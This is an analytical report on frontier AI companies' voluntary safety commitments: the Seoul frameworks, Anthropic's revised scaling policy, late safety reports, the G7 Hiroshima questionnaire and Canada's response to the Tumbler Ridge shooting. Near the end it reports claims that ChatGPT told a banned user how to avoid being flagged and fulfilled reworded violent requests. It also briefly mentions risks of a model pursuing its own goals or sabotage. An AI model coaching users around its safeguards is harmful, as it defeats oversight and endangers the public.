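The frameworks vary considerably in how firmly they are worded. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Amazon says that its developers will "apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold, but METR found no condition for halting development in Amazon's framework. Cohere's framework has neither thresholds nor halting conditions, and deals largely with risks such as malware, insecure code and discrimination. Cohere had promised a framework "focused on severe risks",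 but Stelling and colleagues record that it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on those risks was immature.

METR recorded only whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, also graded how fully each company had committed to it. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it treated in exemplary fashion. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

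| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Thresholds, per METR | Condition for halting release | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
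| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

The six companies with all three elements also have the six highest scores, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. Two groups using different methods produced roughly the same ranking, which is some reason to trust it. G42's third place calls for caution because, as the graders disclose, SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

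Two other ratings also cast doubt on Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Both ratings also count things like safety research and reports on individual models. Meta seems to have made firmer written promises but done less safety work than Google.

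The low scores don't prove that any company broke its Seoul commitments, because Stelling and colleagues set a much higher standard than the Seoul text does, and they call their benchmark aspirational. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%, though that is three times the median of 18%.

Some of their findings bear directly on what the companies signed. The companies promised thresholds that could be checked, yet all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. They also promised to assign internal roles and responsibilities, but the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. METR found accountability measures in every framework,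 so the usual weakness is that a company mentions oversight without saying who will do it.

### Anthropic's check on itself

A company could score well with SaferAI and then ignore its framework, since the graders read only the documents. Evidence about daily practice is scarce. Some of the best comes from Anthropic, which reviewed its first year under its framework and in October 2024 published the lapses it found.

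Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin its framework required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models, and then revised the framework. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement to forecast how much a model might improve.

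The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. Its reasons for the changes were also sensible, because it had found that a three-month cycle produced rushed tests. But a company that writes its own rules can always get back into compliance by relaxing them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a change is an improvement or an excuse.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no detailed account of its safety tests that day. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a company's description of a model and its testing, when it launched the production version. But days earlier Google had opened the model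 to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google expanded it with a 17-page document on specific tests, in which it concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google seems to have published a longer report in late June (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

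For months Google would not say whether AISI was one of those testers. It had given the institute earlier versions of Gemini, but when Fortune (2025) asked in April whether the British or American institute had examined this version, Google's statement did not address the question.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories, who now number 63, include members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they accuse the company of breaking paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, under which companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, and call this "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

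- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for future safety reports
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied to the letter that the company was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. It also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

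AISI's late access was probably the most important fact in the dispute, but it did not breach the Seoul text. Companies promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. They promised to consider outside evaluations, such as those by their home governments, only "as appropriate", and Google's home government is the United States, not Britain. Still, the late access was a step backwards, because Google DeepMind had apparently been the first company to give AISI an unreleased model.

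The parliamentarians had a stronger case on paragraph VIII, which calls for companies to explain the role of outsiders. Google took five months to confirm that AISI had been involved. The text sets no deadline for such an explanation, but a company that declines to answer a direct question about that role does not seem to be explaining it.

Google's description of the release as experimental is a weak defence. The Seoul text does not define deployment, so the company could argue that it had not yet deployed the model. But if making a model available to hundreds of millions of people does not count as deployment, the promise to assess models before deployment covers very little. The letter also had a weakness. It said that only a minimal model card had appeared after a month, but a 17-page document on the tests was available by 28 April.

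AISI's access seems to have improved with the next major version. In a question recorded in Hansard in January 2026, an MP assumed that Google DeepMind had given the institute Gemini 3 before release. There is no good evidence on whether the letter contributed to this.

### Grok 4 and other late reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, and TIME found that none had followed in the weeks after. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a case of a company failing to follow its own framework, in which xAI had promised to share the results of its evaluations.

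At that point xAI had only its draft framework of February 2025, and it is unclear whether that covered Grok 4. Either way, xAI and the other signatories had separately affirmed in the Seoul text that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, and that promise did not depend on a finished framework. Google gave a reason for its delay, while TIME quotes none from xAI.

Stelling and colleagues also note that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. xAI had included the figures only as examples and had never adopted them as limits, which makes their removal less damning. Even so, removing a figure a month after releasing a model that exceeds it invites suspicion, and xAI could have reduced some of that suspicion by explaining the change.

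Other signatories also published late or said little.

| Model | Company | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | Brief card 22 days later; test details on 28 April | The release was experimental | TIME |
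| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Card about as brief as Google's | None reported | Nolan |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | None planned | It was not a frontier model | Nolan |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | None at launch or in the following weeks | None reported | TIME |

OpenAI has a good defence for GPT-4.1, because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models and OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. But the company decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models.

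Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks online, is a more serious case than the short delay suggests. METR notes that OpenAI found versions without safeguards were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. That ability defines the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework. The public had access to the tool for three weeks before OpenAI published the report explaining how close the underlying model was to that threshold.

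### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The dispute over Anthropic is about the Seoul promise to halt.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required level 3 safeguards, or equally good interim measures, for any model that needed them. Otherwise, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place.

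Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as level 3, but the stronger protections for more dangerous models are now mostly recommendations to the industry.

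| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company stops | "not to develop or deploy" if it cannot keep risks below thresholds | "we will pause training" until the required security is in place | It will delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| If competitors are less careful | No exception | It might lower its required safeguards | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
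| Link to Seoul | – | The policy "helps satisfy" the commitments | Not mentioned |

Both situations concern models Anthropic calls highly capable, which include any that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither condition would hold if Anthropic were level with a careless competitor, which is when keeping a promise to pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

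Anthropic added new duties at the same time. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress against them. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In April 2026 the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit.

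### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also described three ways the old policy had not worked as it had hoped.

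The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second was that governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. The third was that the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

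The company says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. The post also raises the question of why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

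Williams and Freund give a more sympathetic account in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They say they disliked the change at first but came round to it. Their main worry was that releasing a dangerous model after promising to pause would badly damage a company's reputation, whereas reporting that risks are too high would not provoke the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and they thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should campaign harder for regulation.

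Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would have to admit the risk and press the US government to act. In the original 2023 policy, the exception had covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic widened it in the second version, which took effect in October 2024, five months after the company signed the Seoul commitments.

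Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. At least two of the six companies that METR credits with both halting conditions, Anthropic and Google, had therefore left themselves a way out if competitors were less careful.

Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise nobody will follow. That is a good reason for Anthropic to have changed its policy, but a poorer answer to people who had relied on the old one. Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its promise was binding.

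The timing is also open to criticism. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder. Two weeks later a new policy removed the threshold, leaving only the higher one about compressing two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's favour, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the threshold had not required one, and the report covered some of what the formal case would have covered.

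### Whether the new policy breaks the Seoul promise

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has built or released a model whose risks it believed were above its thresholds. When it published version 3.0, it said the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. In February, it withdrew a promise before having to act on it.

The Seoul text may allow that. Companies may revise their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" if they explain the change publicly, and those approaches include the promise to halt in paragraph IV. Read literally, the text fixes only broad outcomes, such as managing risks effectively. Anthropic met the condition of public explanation by publishing its reasons at length and recording the change in a public log.

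The stricter reading is that a company may change how it decides when to halt, but may not drop the commitment to halt. This seems closer to what the governments thought they were getting, since a promise to halt is of little use if a company can remove it when it is about to apply. On this reading, Anthropic no longer commits to what it signed. Version 3.0 expressly allows for cases in which the company judges industry-wide AI risk to be high but goes ahead anyway, partly because its own models add little to that risk. Anthropic's board and an independent trust would have to approve the risk report in such a case. The Seoul text contains no similar exception, although its definition of a threshold is so broad that a company might try to write one in.

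### No official judge

The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, names nobody to decide whether a company has kept its promises.

The British government had several chances to give its own verdict on Google's compliance. In June and July 2025, before the parliamentarians' letter, MPs asked the technology department about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's compliance, whether ministers would discuss the matter with the company, and what ministers were doing to make sure that all the signatories honoured their commitments. The first two questions appear on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, the first of them on a page titled *Google* (2025). The third is in Hansard.

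Feryal Clark, then a minister in the department, gave nearly the same answer each time. She said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in "ongoing discussions" with the major developers about their frameworks. She also welcomed a recent Google publication, presumably its longer report on the model. AISI may have asked Google for an explanation in private, but no public request for one is known.

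The government had planned to be firmer. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, according to TIME, Britain had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration.

None of the coverage of the three disputes mentions a response from South Korea. Under the Seoul commitments, Korea had better standing than Britain, its co-host, with at least some companies. As the home government of Naver and Samsung, it could expect to have input on their thresholds and to see details they withheld from the public. Britain is the home government of none of the 20 signatories. METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework, and Samsung did not publish any for severe risks.

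No one has the authority to rule on whether a company has kept its Seoul commitments, so basic questions of interpretation stay open: when a model counts as deployed, how soon the company must publish a report, and how far its approach can change before it has abandoned the promise. Google could say it was fulfilling its commitments, and the parliamentarians could say it had failed to honour them. Campaigners and researchers assess compliance instead, but each group applies its own standard. Saying that a company kept a Seoul promise therefore means that it passed a particular group's test, or that nobody with power over it has objected.

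California has gone further with a law that requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic addresses such laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it might not be fined for breaking a promise that it makes only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

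## Japan and the Hiroshima Process: who reported, and what the reports contain

Japan's initiative led to a questionnaire about how companies manage the risks of AI. Thirteen companies promised in February 2025 to fill it in, and all of them had done so by the end of October, a much better record than the Seoul signatories had with their safety frameworks. But OpenAI's first report mostly restates or links to what the company had already published, and Anthropic's refers readers to the company's website for nearly everything. Nobody checks either report. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not filed one.

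### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the group's summit that May. G7 leaders issued the code of conduct that autumn with no way to check whether companies followed it.

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024. That March, ministers meeting in Trento assigned the OECD to develop monitoring tools, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The monitoring was to cover only organisations that volunteered.

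The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024. The organisations included start-ups, universities and firms that sell compliance audits, as well as developers of advanced AI, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The finished reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

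Japan can therefore take credit for the code, but it shares credit for the reports with Italy and the OECD. Its main contribution since 2023 has been recruiting supporters for the process. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of governments, which had 66 members by March 2026. A parallel group for companies and other organisations had 38 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

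Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, count 39 questions in the original questionnaire. They fall into seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- publishing reports on advanced AI systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
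- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- researching AI safety and ways to reduce harm to society
- using AI for human and global benefit

Most of the questions are open-ended, and the form sets no length or format for the answers. A company can describe one model, its policies in general, or both.

The OECD states in a disclaimer that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. Filing a report is therefore evidence only of formal compliance.

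### Who filed

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists the 13 companies that pledged to take part. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The other six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

The OECD had asked for reports by 15 April 2025. Its register dates seven of the 13 reports to that day or earlier and five to the following eight days. The register gives publication dates, so some of those five may have arrived on time. Amazon's report is dated 31 October, more than six months after the deadline.

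The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first round, lists 19 participants. Twelve were pledgers. The other seven were mostly small firms, and one was a Korean preparatory school. Other published totals of 20, 24 and 25 are later counts of the same list. It had reached 25 by the end of 2025 and had not grown when CAIDP checked it in May 2026.

A further 35 reports appeared in October and November 2026, 31 of them on a single day. Sixteen came from organisations updating an earlier report, which the OECD encourages them to do every year.

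| Company | Pledged in February 2025 | First report | Update by end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 |
| Google | Yes | 18 April 2025 | Probably 2 October 2026 |
| Amazon | Yes | 31 October 2025 | None |
| Cohere | No | 2 October 2026 | – |
| Mistral AI | No | None | – |
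| Meta | No | None | – |
| xAI | No | None | – |

Of the three absentees, only Mistral has said it will report. In May, the OECD (2026) listed Mistral and Amazon among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new version of the questionnaire. The OECD wanted reports by 1 September for its next review but accepts them at any time, so neither company has strictly broken its pledge. Meta and xAI appear on neither list of pledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also recorded no submission from Meta, xAI or Mistral up to early June.

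Companies outside the G7 can report, and some from Israel, Romania and India have, although the same index exempts three Chinese developers because they are not based in a G7 country. According to Bogen and colleagues, an organisation qualified in the first cycle if its country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule excluded companies from 13 members of Japan's Friends Group. One of the 13 is the United Arab Emirates, home of G42, which had published a fuller safety framework than most of the American signatories at Seoul.

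Which organisations filed seems to depend a good deal on which government was asking. Japanese companies were the largest national group in the first round. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, ten of the 19 newcomers were French, and no French organisation had filed the year before. A government can evidently get many of its own firms to file, but the number of Seoul signatories filing stayed at five in 2025 and 2026, as Cohere joined and Amazon dropped out.

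### Outside testing in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports within ten minutes of each other on the evening of 15 April 2025, but the reports otherwise have little in common.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers all 39 questions, but 36 of the answers refer the reader to the Transparency Hub, a part of Anthropic's website. When asked whether independent experts help it assess risks, the company names a section of the Hub but no testers. The answer omits that AISI had by then tested two of Anthropic's models before release, which would have reflected well on the company.

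OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives details of outside testing. OpenAI says it has worked with the American and British AI institutes and with two private testers, METR and Apollo Research. It also says it used more than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them, before launching GPT-4o. They had access to versions of the model over several months.

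Almost none of this was new. OpenAI had already described the work in the system cards for GPT-4o and o1, which it links to. For o1, it refers readers to the findings of METR and Apollo but omits those of the two government institutes, as the system card did. The only detail that may be new is a reference to "voluntary agreements" with both institutes in August 2024, when OpenAI had announced only one, with the American institute. This may just be loose wording.

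Japan also has an AI safety institute, which OpenAI does not mention. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes it as an agency set up in February 2024, within the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, to study methods for assessing AI safety. It has published a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover, which is a different job from AISI's. OpenAI named the American and British institutes only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence about whether it has ever given the Japanese institute access to a model.

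### Incidents and safety reports

On incidents, Anthropic again refers to the Hub and adds that it has signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum has also announced the agreement.

OpenAI writes at more length. It keeps logs of significant incidents, reviews their causes and holds the records for its security audits. It says it shares information with customers and partners, makes regulatory disclosures "where required", and publishes posts about incidents with a broader impact. It decides case by case how much to disclose.

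OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Its Hiroshima report could easily give readers the impression that it had a rule for telling governments about them. The index containing the survey reply came out more than a year after the report, so the policy could in theory have changed in between, but it would be odd for a company to have had such a rule and dropped it. Nothing in the report is false. The OECD's question was less direct than the institute's. It asked whether the company shared information "as appropriate", and OpenAI answered in similarly general terms.

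The reports are more useful where they let a reader compare promises. Anthropic says it publishes a model card, system card or addendum "with each model release", a commitment that an outsider can check. OpenAI says it "typically" does so for significant releases that advance the frontier or bring new risks. That allows exceptions, and OpenAI made one the same month, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

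### Whether the reports added anything

The reports give some minor details of internal procedure without linking to an earlier publication, so these may have been new. OpenAI mentions a Deployment Safety Board, set up with Microsoft, that reviews some launches. Anthropic says all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join. Neither company discloses a test result, incident or threshold that it had not already disclosed.

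The Future of Life Institute nevertheless classes each of the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a "substantive submission". That is hard to defend for Anthropic's report, which consists of pointers to the Hub. The Hub may well contain good answers, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, and that would change the content of the report too. Readers would need an archived copy of the website to see what Anthropic told the G7 in April 2025.

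Linking has some merit. Governments and campaigners repeatedly ask these companies for much the same information, and answers maintained on one page are more likely to stay consistent than answers spread across a dozen forms. The G7 had also wanted to avoid duplicating other reporting schemes. A short summary beside each link would have met both needs.

Anthropic's report is an extreme case of a common pattern. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Most gave few figures and did not separate the organisation's existing practices from its plans. Many described testing programmes without giving an error rate or benchmark score. Developers of the largest models, who face the most scrutiny and have the most to report,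 sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms.

The criticism carries some weight because Brookings receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Bogen and colleagues are also fairly sympathetic to the scheme. They blame part of the vagueness on the questions, many of which cover whether an organisation does something but not how.

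### What the OECD made of the first round

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out in September 2025 and covers the first 20 reports. A summary, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. Large technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks.

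The thresholds were already in the companies' published safety frameworks. The finding most relevant to conduct is that several participants said filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive staff talking to each other. This is a real but modest effect, though the evidence is self-reported and it is unclear from the summary whether any frontier lab was among the participants.

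In its press release, the OECD (2025) went further and announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The OECD does not verify the reports, so it knows only that the companies say this. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the companies also said European legislation was shaping how they governed AI. To the extent that this is true, the Hiroshima reports record practices that the EU helped to bring about.

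Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from reporting. That is a reasonable concern in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits a weakness would score below one that stays vague. But if nobody compares the reports, a company gains little by writing a careful one, and Anthropic's thin report did it no harm.

### Version 2.0 and frontier models

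On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, designed mainly to bring in small and medium-sized firms. Its press release says the changes extend the scheme "beyond large model developers". Checkboxes replaced many of the open questions, and labels now show which questions suit model developers, application developers, and organisations that only use AI.

A form simple enough for a school or a ten-person start-up will probably let OpenAI tell the public less about its frontier models on some subjects. A lab can now describe most of its security measures by ticking boxes, such as one for limiting access to valuable AI assets, which any competent company would tick. Each block of boxes usually ends with a request for a description, but a company can keep that as short as it likes. Having more reports from small firms does no harm in itself, because readers can search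 the register by name.

In other places the new form is tougher on frontier labs than the old one. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework v2.0* includes a required question on how an organisation defines the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, with a note citing the Seoul commitments. Another question covers who has the authority to release a model, what evidence they need and who must sign off. Both topics are among those on which Stelling and colleagues found the companies' safety frameworks weakest, so a full answer to either would give the public useful information. New questions about AI agents include whether the organisation can interrupt them or withdraw their permissions.

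The form allows a company without formal thresholds to describe its general policies instead. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies answer in the form itself, even if that meant copying from documents they had already published, but the instructions at the top of version 2.0 do not ask them to. The OECD still does not verify what companies submit.

In the question closest to the British dispute over early access, companies are asked whether national AI safety institutes take part in their outside red-teaming. A single yes or no covers testing before and after release, and companies are not asked to name the institute or the model. Google could truthfully have answered yes, even though it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

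## Canada: a voluntary code few labs signed, and OpenAI's changes after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In 2023 Canada offered companies a voluntary code, but none of the best-known frontier labs signed it. In February 2026 a user OpenAI had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ministers threatened OpenAI with legislation, and the company made written promises within two days of its executives meeting them.

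By early December OpenAI said it had got better at detecting banned users who return. There was little public evidence about its other promises. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is not known to have published its review of the company's procedures, and a bill to regulate chatbots was still in committee.

### The code of 2023

Companies that sign the code agree to act on six principles: safety, accountability, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and the validity and robustness of their systems. Developers of systems open to the public take on further duties, such as outside audits before release. The code also calls for monitoring harmful uses, but not for telling the police about dangerous users.

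More than 40 organisations had signed the code by 2025, including Cohere and IBM, which build their own models, and Canadian firms such as BlackBerry and Telus. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. All five had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they were not opposed to voluntary promises in general. They may have seen little to gain from a separate code for one mid-sized market.

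Signatories did not have to file reports, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they followed the code. The bill meant to follow it, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025. When ministers confronted OpenAI a year later, they had no law to enforce and no Canadian commitment to hold the company to.

### From the ban to the attack

OpenAI's automated system flagged the future attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but, as O'Leary wrote in her letter to ministers, did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Even if reviewers found an imminent threat to others, OpenAI's policy was that it "may contact law enforcement", not that it must, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety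 checks may trigger police action*.

Other accounts of the decision are less favourable. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police (cited in Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia announced on 21 September 2026 that it had filed a lawsuit in California. The suit alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

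If OpenAI's reviewers failed to see the danger, better criteria might be enough to fix the problem. If they saw it and their superiors overruled them, it also matters who makes the final decision, and none of OpenAI's published promises to Canada addresses that.

The attacker had also opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. Mark Follman of the American magazine Mother Jones later reviewed large parts of both accounts' histories. According to Vennavally-Rao, Follman says ChatGPT explained why it had flagged the earlier material and suggested how to avoid being flagged again. He also says it refused some violent requests but complied when the user reworded them. If that is right, the product's safeguards failed as well as the decision about the police. Most of what OpenAI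 later promised Canada concerns what happens after its systems flag a user.

On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed two family members at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school.

### Two meetings and a letter

Evan Solomon, the AI minister, and three cabinet colleagues met OpenAI executives in Ottawa on 24 February. Solomon complained afterwards that "no substantial new safety measures were presented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The ministers gave the company a chance to propose a plan before they turned to legislation.

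OpenAI's letter followed on 26 February. The next day Solomon said the letter lacked "a detailed plan" for carrying out its promises, as Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports. He wanted to know how the company's reviewers reached decisions, applied thresholds, and balanced privacy against public safety.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the letter "cold comfort". According to Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, he argued that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they faced no apparent consequences for missing them. Taylor Owen of McGill University, a member of the government's expert group on online safety, also objected to the ministers' method, arguing that the government should use regulation to make companies comply rather than threaten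 it to get them to regulate themselves.

On 4 March Solomon spoke by video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By Solomon's account, Altman repeated the promises of a direct contact for the RCMP and of local help for users in distress, and agreed to three more things:

- OpenAI would review cases it had previously flagged and report to the RCMP any that met its new standard.
- It would give the government a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and repeat violators.
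- It would assess how Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing could take part in reviewing high-risk Canadian cases.

Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reports all three promises, based on the minister's statement. OpenAI's spokesperson told BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, that the two men had discussed stronger referral criteria and attention to "country and community context", but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). That review, the promise most likely to uncover another missed warning, is known from Solomon's statement rather than OpenAI's.

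### What OpenAI had changed before the meetings

If OpenAI's dating is right, the change that would have mattered most in this case was not a response to the ministers. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company had consulted outside experts and made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts had begun to help with hard cases. Under the revised rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

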